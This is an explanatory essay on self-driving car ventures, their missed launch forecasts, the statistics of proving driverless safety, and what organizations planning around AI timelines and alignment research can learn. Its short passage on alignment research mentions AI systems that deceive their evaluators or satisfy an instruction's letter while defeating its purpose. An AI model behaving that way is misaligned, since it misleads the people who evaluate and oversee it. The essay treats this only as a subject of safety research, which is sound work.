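# Lessons from failed self-driving car ventures for organizations that plan around AI timelines

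## The companies, the technology and the meaning of AI timelines

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the driving. Between 2015 and 2024, carmakers and technology companies spent tens of billions of dollars on such cars, mostly because they believed that cars with no human driver would be common within a few years. Uber, Ford and General Motors gave up their driverless-car ventures. Volkswagen left the one it shared with Ford but still planned a self-driving service with other partners. Waymo, a sister company of Google, kept going and now sells driverless rides, as do a few other companies.

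The episode is useful to people outside the car industry because it is a well-documented case of large organizations betting on when an AI technology would arrive. Organizations that plan around far more capable AI have to make similar bets. Some of them build AI. Others do or fund research on making it safe, and have to decide how to allocate limited money and staff when nobody knows how long they have.

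### Who is driving

People use "self-driving" for systems that differ greatly in who is responsible for the car at a given moment. Engineers sort them on a scale from Level 0, where the car at most gives warnings or brakes in an emergency, to Level 5, where it can drive itself on any road in any conditions. Most of this history concerns Level 2 and Level 4. The difference between them is easiest to see on a single trip, such as a four-mile drive across town to the dentist, with traffic lights, a stretch of main road and, this morning, unannounced roadworks.

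In a car with driver assistance (Level 2), the patient sits behind the wheel and is the driver. The system steers, accelerates and brakes. Under NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the driver nonetheless stays fully responsible and has to watch the road the whole way. If the car drifts toward the cones, the driver must correct it. A driver who is reading a message at that moment is still the driver. The standard behind the scale, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), assigns a level according to the role the design gives each party, whatever the person in the seat is actually doing. (At Level 3 the system drives, but a person has to be available to take over when it asks.)

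In a driverless car (Level 4), everyone in the car is a passenger and can sit in the back. The system does all the driving, and if a part fails, it has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. It can drive only in the area and conditions it was built for, which engineers call its operational design domain. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. That vehicle is Level 4, and so is a taxi that can drive in downtown San Francisco at night. A buyer or an investor therefore can't learn much from the level alone about how much driving a system can do.

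A robotaxi is a driverless car that the public can hail for a ride, usually through a phone app. Driverless passenger cars reach the public as robotaxis because, as NHTSA points out, consumers cannot buy a Level 4 car. A company that develops a driverless car has to run a fleet, or find a partner that will, before it earns money from passengers.

Companies first test self-driving cars with a safety driver, who must take over when the system fails. A test car might handle every traffic light and then misjudge roadworks, forcing the safety driver to take the wheel. To someone on the pavement, the ride looks much like a driverless one. When Uber offered its first rides in Pittsburgh in September 2016, two people sat in front, and Fortune (2016) reported that they stepped in every few miles on a trip of about an hour. Removing the safety driver can take years. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats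 up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) reports that Motional, the carmaker Hyundai's self-driving company, has been testing cars with Uber in Las Vegas since 2022, with people on board who could take control at any moment. Motional did not open a fully driverless commercial service there until 2 December 2026, according to Nam's *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026).

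When a robotaxi with no safety driver aboard cannot find a way past roadworks, it stops and requests help from remote staff. In this process, called remote assistance, a staff member looks through the car's cameras and sends a new path around the cones, or confirms that the object in the lane is an empty bag that the car can drive over. The car still does the driving. If the staff member steered and braked in real time, that would be remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation.

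The distinction matters for judging how far a company has progressed, since a service that needs one remote driver per car saves no labour. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that staff respond only to requests from the car, that the system can reject their advice, and that about 70 of them are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Some of those cars are presumably parked, so each staff member covers fewer than 43 cars on the road, but still too many to be driving them. These figures do not show how often the cars ask for help.

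### The ventures

Four companies come up throughout this history.

Uber started its self-driving unit, later named the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in Pittsburgh in February 2015, through a partnership announced by Carnegie Mellon University (2015). In December 2020 it transferred the unit to the start-up Aurora, investing $400 million in Aurora and taking a 26% stake as part of the deal (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*).

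Brian Salesky, who had helped start Google's self-driving project, and Peter Rander, who came from Uber's, founded Argo AI in late 2016. Ford began funding it in 2017 and Volkswagen in 2020. Naughton and Raymunt (2022) reported in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* that both carmakers withdrew in October 2022 and Argo closed, leading Ford to write down $2.7 billion.

Cruise began as a San Francisco start-up in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. On 10 December 2024, GM, which by then owned about 90% of Cruise, announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work (GM, 2024). It had spent nearly $10 billion on the work, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*.

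Waymo started inside Google in 2009 and became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016. According to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), the company opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought its driverless service to 14 cities.

The table adds six more ventures, two of which (Aurora and Starsky Robotics) put driverless trucks first.

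| Venture | Start | Main funder | Outcome as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | Alphabet | Driverless robotaxis in 14 cities |
| Cruise | 2013 | General Motors | GM ended robotaxi funding in December 2024 |
| Zoox | 2014 | Amazon (owner since 2020) | Announced paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas from August 2026 |
| Apple's car project | 2014 | Apple | Apple cancelled it in 2024 |
| Uber ATG | 2015 | Uber | Went to Aurora in a deal of December 2020 |
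| Starsky Robotics | 2015 | Venture capital | Closed in 2020 |
| Argo AI | 2016 | Ford, Volkswagen | Closed in October 2022 |
| Nuro | 2016 | SoftBank and other investors | Moved from its own delivery vehicles to licensing its driving software |
| Aurora | 2017 | Amazon, Sequoia and others | Runs commercial driverless trucks |
| Motional | 2020 | Hyundai | Driverless robotaxis in Las Vegas from December 2026 |

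Uber ATG, Argo AI, Cruise and Apple's project all ended because a parent company stopped funding them. Here, "parent company" means one that owns or mainly funds a venture and can end it. None of these parents had shown that the technology could not work, and other companies now carry passengers in the kind of car these ventures were trying to build.

The outcomes also depend on when one looks. On 18 October 2022, *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) cited figures showing that 14 self-driving technology companies that had recently gone public had lost an average of 81% of their market value since listing. It asked which big backer would give up next and named Alphabet, GM, Apple and Amazon as the ones to watch. Ford, which was not on that list, pulled out of Argo eight days later. Apple and GM gave up in 2024. Amazon stayed, and Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to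 start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reported that its robotaxi company would start charging for rides within days of getting permission from the US road safety agency. Anyone drawing lessons in late 2022 would have had good reason to conclude that the whole field had failed, and the outcomes in the right-hand column may change again by 2030.

These ten cases are also not independent, because people moved between the companies. Salesky went from Google to Argo and Rander from Uber to Argo. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's team, became chief executive of Aurora, which later absorbed Uber's unit. Uber had staffed that unit partly by hiring about 40 faculty and researchers from Carnegie Mellon, according to Fortune. People who have worked in the same few laboratories probably share assumptions about how long a problem will take to solve, so agreement among their forecasts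 is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Driverless cars show why the level has to be stated. In December 2026, a visitor to Las Vegas can hail a driverless car, but nobody can buy one from a dealer. Whether a 2016 prediction that driverless cars would arrive within ten years was right therefore depends on what "arrive" meant.

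For AI in general, a common threshold is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilization. One marker suggested in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI, is the point when AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress. AI reaches the chosen threshold within a few years in short timelines and after a decade or more in long ones.

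Since nobody knows the date, the estimate is best given as a probability distribution, a set of chances spread over the possible years. The essay's main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*. It concerns AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Write F(t) for the probability that such a system exists by year t. Three summaries of the forecast then come out as follows:

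- The peak, or mode, is the single likeliest year, the one in which F rises fastest. It is 2028, and F has reached only 27% by then.
- The median is the year in which F reaches 50%. It is 2030.
- The 80% range runs from the year in which F reaches 10% to the year in which it reaches 90%. It stretches from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The three differ because the distribution is skewed. The system cannot arrive in the past, so the early side is short, while delays can last decades. F rises from 10% to 50% in about three years, then takes more than twenty to reach 90%. Someone who became more pessimistic about the slow cases could move their probability from the 2050s to the 2080s without changing the peak or the median.

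A single year therefore leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Kokotajlo's own numbers imply that the system will probably not exist by the year he considers most likely. The median is a better summary, but most people who hear "four years" take it to mean three to five, and miss the 10% chance that the system comes within about a year and the 10% chance that it takes more than 25. The same forecast gives a 28% chance that the system arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

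Forecasters' reputations can suffer too. Forethought expects some people to treat the forecasters as discredited once 2027 passes without dramatic events, because so many news outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a precise prediction.

A plan needs dates, and "some time between next year and 2050" is little help in drawing up a budget. The essay concedes that "no idea when it will happen" understates the information in the distribution. It also warns officials against treating a wide range as permission to pick the most convenient year in it. If the volcano beside a town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor still has to plan for an eruption.

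### Alignment research and its unknown deadline

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Some researchers develop training methods that give a system fewer ways to follow the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. Others test whether systems deceive their evaluators, or study what happens inside a system when it produces an answer. AI companies, universities and non-profits do this work, and much of its value depends on it being ready before the systems that need it are.

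People who plan AI safety work must decide, as the backers of driverless cars did, how much to commit to work whose deadline is unknown. Testing an existing model may produce useful results in months. Training students or founding a new research field takes many years, but may achieve far more if those years are available. The main difference is that a car company runs out of money if the technology comes late, while a safety group can also fail because the technology arrives before the group's work is done.

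The essay gives the example of a book that needs about five years to go from plan to influence. If there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within those five years, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In general, a project worth V that takes until year T keeps V × (1 − F(T)), where F(T) is the probability that transformative AI arrives by year T. On Kokotajlo's forecast, which uses a somewhat different threshold, a project that finishes at his median of 2030 keeps about half its value. The formula assumes that work finished after the AI arrives is worth nothing, and that work finished before then is worth the same whenever the AI arrives. The second assumption is doubtful, because Forethought expects AI safety to be more neglected now than it will be later, and so gives extra weight to direct work done early.

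## How launch dates were forecast and how far they missed

During the 2010s, executives publicly announced launch dates for driverless cars. Those dates have all passed, so we can check the forecasts against what happened, which we can't yet do for forecasts of transformative AI.

### The public targets

On 16 August 2016 Ford promised a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals within five years, as Durbin reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016). The Machinist quoted the company as promising a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation" by 2021, for a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. In March 2020, according to SAE International's *The Mind of Argo AI* (2020), Ford still planned to launch in 2021, but only with its first units, in three cities, late in the year. Anyone tracking only the launch year would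 have missed this reduction in scope.

GM was more ambitious. On 30 November 2017 its president, Dan Ammann, told investors that GM would be ready to deploy the technology "in large scale, in the most complex environments, in 2019". The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* reports his condition that GM keep up its "current rate of change". The Associated Press reported that the cars would have no human backup driver, but that executives would not say how many cars there would be or in which cities. Vanian (2017) quotes a second condition from Ammann, that safety would determine when GM removed the driver. GM therefore got its date by assuming that its recent rate of progress would continue, and the two conditions left it room to miss that date.

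On 31 May 2018, Waymo announced an agreement with Fiat Chrysler for up to 62,000 Pacifica Hybrid minivans. They were for a driverless service that would open around Phoenix before the end of the year and then expand to other US markets, as Fox News (2018) reported. Fiat Chrysler had delivered 600 minivans by then, and Fortune (2018) noted that Waymo gave no details of the terms. Because 62,000 was a maximum, the announcement showed investors how large Waymo hoped to become but committed the company to very little.

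*Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) lists forecasts from several companies, including some by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. In 2013 Musk expected Tesla to be making self-driving cars by 2016. In 2019 he expected a car without a steering wheel or pedals "probably two years from now". The two predictions describe slightly different cars, but after six years the expected wait had fallen by roughly one year, from three to two. Baidu, Toyota and Honda all named 2020, and Lyft's president thought most Lyft rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years.

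| Target | At the target date | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: driverless cars in commercial service in 2021 | No driverless service | Argo, which was writing the software, closed in 2022 |
| GM: large-scale driverless service in several cities in 2019 | No launch | GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo: driverless service in Phoenix by the end of 2018 | Not yet open to the public | Opened in October 2020; 14 cities by September 2026 |
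| Waymo: up to 62,000 minivans, no public deadline | No date to test | At least 3,600 cars of all models in September 2026 |
| Musk: self-driving Teslas by 2016 | Driver assistance only | Tesla was still testing robotaxis in a few US cities in February 2026 |
| Musk: a car with no wheel or pedals by 2021 | No such car on sale | As above |

Waymo opened in Phoenix about 22 months late. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's city-by-city fleet numbers, several of which are minimums. The fleet figure is their sum, about 6% of 62,000. Some of those cars are Ojais, a newer van in service in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The table gives Tesla's position as the Associated Press (2026) described it.

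Ford and GM both stopped before delivering what they had promised, so their delays can't be measured. The average delay among companies that eventually launched would therefore make the industry's forecasts look more accurate than they were.

### Targets, prices and probabilities

People often cite the dates companies announced, the sums investors paid, and what experts said as evidence of what the industry believed in those years, but these measure different things.

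A target gives staff, suppliers and investors a date to organize around, but it doesn't include the probability of meeting that date. Ammann could have told investors the same thing whether he privately gave 2019 an 80% or a 20% chance.

A high price is also weak evidence that the buyer expected success. A buyer who pays C for a business that would be worth V if it succeeded breaks even when the chance of success is C/V. GM paid more than $1 billion for Cruise in 2016. If it thought a successful robotaxi business would be worth $20 billion, a chance of about 5% would have justified the price. GM did hope for large returns. The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017) reported Ammann's view that a single self-driving car could eventually bring in "several hundred thousands of dollars" over its lifetime.

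Ford had a large stake in driverless cars and an early launch date, while the expert leading the company it funded was sceptical of short timelines. It put $1 billion into Argo in February 2017. That October, Argo's chief executive, Bryan Salesky, wrote in an essay that people who expected driverless cars to be everywhere within a few years were "not well connected to the state of the art" or not committed to deploying it safely (quoted in Jalopnik's *Ford-Backed Startup Calls Out Practically Everyone For Overhyping Self-Driving Cars*). Ford promoted the essay on its own media site under the title *A Decade after DARPA* (2017).

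Salesky's warning did not strictly contradict Ford's target, because he was denying that driverless cars would be everywhere and Ford had promised one commercial service four years later. In December 2019 he was still saying much the same, telling Axios in *Keeping expectations for self-driving cars in check* (2019) that the benefits would come slowly. He gave no probability either time, so nobody can score his forecasts for accuracy.

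### Christiano's bet

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He went on to make about a dozen similar bets because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, 50 to 60% by the middle of 2017, and below 50% by 2018. He lost the bet. The first deployment he thought might qualify was in Phoenix in 2022, and San Francisco was close by July 2023.

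Looking back, he thought he should have said 30 to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he had given too little weight to how long things usually take and to what experts know but find hard to explain. At 60%, he expected to gain 20 cents on each dollar he staked, but at 35%, the middle of his revised range, the same bet loses an average of 30 cents. He also argued that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology and regulation were mature enough for companies to deploy, so in his view the exact date depended on events that could have gone differently, including a pandemic that hurt ride-hailing.

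A common score for such forecasts is the squared error, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The last column gives the average score each forecast would get if the true chance in 2016 had been 35%.

| Forecast | Actual score (ten cities not reached) | Score had they been reached | Average score if the true chance was 35% |
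|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

Because the event didn't happen, the 10% forecast scored best in the table, and a forecast of 0% would have scored perfectly. Judging forecasters by one event is a weak test because, whenever the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who gave it the lowest probability scores best, whether or not that forecast was reasonable.

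The last column supports Christiano's comparison. If the true chance was q, a forecast of p has an average squared error of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the same for every forecaster, so if the true chance was 35%, forecasts of 10% and 60% are equally bad because they are equally far from it. But this argument only works for someone who already accepts 35% as the true chance. If the true chance was 10%, Christiano's revised range was also too high.

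The outcome does little to settle which figure was right. Failure had a 90% chance if the 10% figure was right and a 65% chance if the 35% figure was. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should therefore, after July 2023, put 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.65), or 58%, on the 10% figure, up from 50%. Telling a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose 10% forecasts come true about a tenth of the time) from a lucky one takes many forecasts about separate events. Christiano's dozen bets nearly all depended on the same few companies in the same seven years, so they don't count as a dozen separate trials. He reports that his other AI predictions missed about equally often in both directions, which is more relevant evidence, though the tally is his own.

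### When the tenth city opened

In the comments under his July 2023 write-up, Christiano gave a new median forecast of two and a half years, or about January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities.

Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2024, followed by Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and, in January 2026, Miami, according to EVMagz. On 24 February 2026 it opened in four more cities, which Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) lists as Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities, so this brought the count to nine. Nashville became the tenth on 7 April 2026, when Waymo began carrying the public there, as Panzer (2026) reported in *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville*. This was three months later than Christiano's median forecast.

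The original bet was on ten US cities and set no size requirement. Counting Orlando, the total reached ten in February 2026, 31 months after the deadline.

The size of the second miss depends on what counts as open to the public:

- Zoox also had a service in Las Vegas, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported its expansion at the start of April. If those rides count, and were available by late February, the tenth city came in February and the miss was one month.
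- Waymo at first admitted riders in Nashville by invitation. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short notices, gives 25 June as the day anyone there could hail a car. Waymo dropped invitations in Dallas on 4 August, and on 14 October Waymo did so in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. A strict reader would put the tenth city at about that point, nine months after the median.

Even a nine-month miss is small for a forecast made two and a half years ahead, but it is less clear how much credit the forecast deserves. Christiano said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements, and he raised the figure from 2 years to 2.5 within a minute of posting it. The question was also easier than in 2016, because a driverless service already existed in Phoenix and the remaining step was for companies to repeat it elsewhere.

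Waymo's own short-term announcements have also held up fairly well. In July 2026 it planned to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By 1 September it had opened to the public in all of those cities except Las Vegas.

Waymo's forecast of demand may prove less accurate. In February the company said it was on track to provide more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts its California total at about 357,000 a week in September. San Francisco and Los Angeles had roughly 2,100 of its 3,600 cars, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was about 600,000. Waymo would have to increase that by about two thirds in three months to reach a million.

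### Was the whole field too optimistic?

People usually blame the missed forecasts on widespread overenthusiasm. Vanian (2020), in *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump*, describes the enthusiasm of 2017 as "approaching delusional" and recalls a financial analyst whose "conservative prediction" was 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020.

Christiano, by contrast, remembers that almost everyone he asked in technology companies, universities and the car industry thought a 50% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high. The three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He attributes the impression of wild optimism to high valuations, vague headlines and Musk.

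His report has obvious limits. Three engineers are a tiny sample, he was recalling conversations from as much as seven years earlier, and someone looking for people to bet against will meet many sceptics. He also omits that Ford and GM gave specific years, so the optimistic forecasts did not come only from vague headlines and Musk. Still, the people he describes doubted a fairly modest claim. Ten cities in seven years is much slower than the large-scale launch in several cities within about two years that GM presented to its investors. Three cities might have satisfied GM's wording, though, so someone could doubt the ten-city claim without doubting GM's. Salesky's essay is independent evidence that at least one senior insider was publicly saying something similar at the time.

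Some insiders made optimistic forecasts even after the first launch dates were missed. Austin Russell, who ran Luminar, a maker of laser sensors for self-driving cars, admitted to Vanian in May 2020 that the industry's assumptions "didn't come true". He then predicted that dealers would be selling several brands of self-driving car by 2025, but they still have no driverless cars for sale.

The executives and analysts who named dates in public can fairly be called wildly optimistic. There is very little evidence of what the engineers expected, but most of it suggests that they expected a longer wait. In 2017, an average of the published dates for the arrival of driverless cars would mostly have reflected the views of people with something to sell.

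## Why a working demonstration was years away from a service

A self-driving car could give a flawless demonstration many years before it was reliable enough to carry the public with nobody at the wheel. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described this gap to Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). In about 2014, a friend working on what is now Waymo gave him a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix six years later and took another six to reach 14 cities.

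### The cost of each nine

Karpathy calls the years in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In his experience every further nine takes about the same amount of work. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so the work W needed to get from a failure rate f₀ to a lower rate f₁ is

W = k × log₁₀(f₀ / f₁)

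where k is the work that one tenfold cut takes. Suppose a car makes a mistake that needs a person to step in once every 100 miles, and the company wants no more than one per million miles. The ratio of the two rates is 10,000, its logarithm is 4, and the work is 4k. Karpathy recalls that Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. That puts k at 1.7 to 2.5 years, and the whole job at roughly 7 to 10 years.

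The last column of the table applies each failure rate to the 33.3 million miles that Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard.

| Failure rate | Work done | Share of original failures removed | Failures per quarter over 33.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 0 | 0% | 333,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 | k | 90% | 33,300 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 2k | 99% | 3,330 |
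| 1 per 100,000 | 3k | 99.9% | 333 |
| 1 per million | 4k | 99.99% | 33 |

Halfway through the work, 99% of the failures are gone, but a fleet of this size would still have more than 3,000 a quarter.

The rule comes from one engineer's rough memory. Karpathy did not define a failure and was unsure whether his team had reached two nines or three. The value of k could also rise if the remaining failures were harder to find, or fall if a better general model let the car handle many unfamiliar scenes at once. The years in this example are therefore much less reliable than the general pattern that visible improvement comes early and most of the work comes later.

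### Rare events

A situation that arises once in a million miles would come up about once a century for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, but about every three days for Waymo's cars in California. A fleet therefore has to handle situations that most drivers never see, and one bad outcome can harm a company far beyond the loss of a car, as happened to Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023.

A simplified example shows why early progress is a poor guide to how much work remains. Suppose a car has one common fault that causes a failure every 1,000 miles, and 1,000 rare faults that each cause one every 10 million miles. Together the rare faults cause a failure every 10,000 miles. When engineers fix the common fault, the failure rate falls by 91%. To cut it by another 90%, they have to fix 900 separate faults, each of which causes a thousandth of the remaining failures.

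Engineers also have to find the rare faults. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Over that distance, the chance of meeting any given rare fault is 1 − e^(−0.13), or 12%. Engineers who fixed every fault the first time it appeared would have removed about 120 of the 1,000 and cut the failure rate by only 12%. Real faults are not so neatly divided, and engineers can look for them in simulation as well as on the road. But a team can infer almost nothing about the number of rare faults from how quickly it fixed the common one.

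### How many miles prove a car safe

Proving that a car is safe is a separate job from making it safe. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to prove that its cars are safe.

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car's failure rate is no higher than F, a company needs a clean record so long that a car with rate F would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

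(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Google had 55 cars at the time.

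That is the minimum distance, and a good car could easily fail the test. A car twice as safe as the human average would be involved in an average of 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of none. The table's last column gives the distance for a more realistic test, which allows for some failures and has an 80% chance of detecting a car that is 20% safer. The times are for the same hundred cars.

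| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show the car is no worse | Miles to show a car is 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

Smaller improvements take longer to prove. For a car only 5% safer than human drivers, the 11 billion miles become 215 billion. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In 1994, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Each software release changes the car too, so some of the miles were driven by a system that the company no longer uses.

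A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, objects that the RAND calculation leaves out everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a self-driving car without other reasons for confidence in it, so the contributor prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose a car is either ten times as safe as a human driver or half as safe. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who gave the safer possibility a 50% chance should raise that to 89%. Someone who started at 10% should raise it to only 47%. The objection is sound, but it helps companies little, since the contributor agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on one's initial confidence.

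### Comparing less severe crashes

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet needs to drive only about a seventieth of the distance to produce evidence about them. Waymo publishes injury comparisons, and the latest covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
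| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police records for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. It does not adjust for time of day. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a Waymo car's advantage over an alert, sober driver is probably smaller.

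Waymo chose these methods itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did one covering 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal road safety agency and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the 736 crashes they kept for analysis, only 22% met that standard. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only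 Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage.

Crash rates depend heavily on what counts as a crash. The institute's figures work out at 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported. Hubbard counts 201 Waymo collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. The California regulator counts any contact, however minor, while most drivers never report a scrape to the police, so comparing the 6.0 with the human figure of 4.06 would misleadingly make Waymo's cars look more dangerous than human drivers.

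Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its total was then just short of RAND's minimum of 275 million, and by late October it had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). But that minimum applies only to a record with no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

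Anyone who infers fewer deaths from fewer injuries assumes that both fall by a similar proportion. The 95% drop in the most serious crashes makes a large reduction in deaths likely, but the size of that reduction is uncertain because the benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

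Nearly all of this evidence came after the cars were on the road. When Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, it had to rely on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument based on test results and the system's design. A company could not wait for statistical proof from driverless miles before launching, because it had to launch to get those miles.

### Narrowing the task

A Level 4 car needs to drive only in a chosen area and conditions, so companies could leave out the situations it handled badly, most simply by limiting the area. Waymo opened first in Phoenix, where human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the streets its cars use, compared with 6.71 in San Francisco. Its five main cities up to June 2026 get no appreciable snow. Earlier in 2026, it took its cars off freeways for more than two months.

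Detailed maps narrow the task further. The software can look up where the lanes and traffic lights are, and focus on detecting what has changed and what other people are doing. But somebody has to map the streets first. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see this as a limit on Waymo's safety figures, since its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Good results on those roads are weak evidence of how the cars would perform on others.

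By Karpathy's rule, leaving out difficult conditions saves relatively little time. If half of a car's failures happen on freeways and in snow, avoiding those conditions cuts the failure rate in half. That saves about 0.3 of a nine (log₁₀ 2), or six to nine months at Tesla's pace. To save a whole nine, the company would have to leave out the conditions that cause 90% of the failures, and the remaining service might be too small to be worth running. Some of the work also comes back whenever the company expands. In the third quarter of 2026, the area covered by Waymo's California filings grew from 1,796 census tracts (small statistical districts) in five counties to 6,298 in 18. The filings show where Waymo plans to operate, and the rollout will be gradual.

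Remote assistance probably saved much more. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in California that quarter in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the quarter before, or about one every 206 miles. If each of these stops counts as a failure, Waymo's cars are still near the top of the first table, with only a little over two nines. Crashes that injure someone are thousands of times rarer, at 0.67 per million miles. Waymo could open a service while its cars still often needed help because a car that stops and waits for advice usually causes a delay, not an injury.

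Karpathy suspects that robotaxi companies have just moved the driver out of sight, though he says he knows nothing specific about Waymo's system. Waymo's small remote staff is evidence against that suspicion. In California, the cars stop for help about four times for every 100 rides, or 73 times an hour across the state. Even allowing for cars in other states, that is only one or two stops an hour for each staff member on duty.

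### Judging how much time is left

Outside planners would mostly have seen demonstrations, which provide little evidence of whether a car is nearly finished or needs another decade. A car that fails once every 100 miles has a 90% chance of completing a ten-mile ride without a failure, while one that fails once every million miles will almost always complete it. Someone who thought they were equally likely to be riding in either car should, after one perfect ride, put only a 53% probability on the better one. Karpathy could therefore learn very little from his perfect ride about how close Waymo was to a service.

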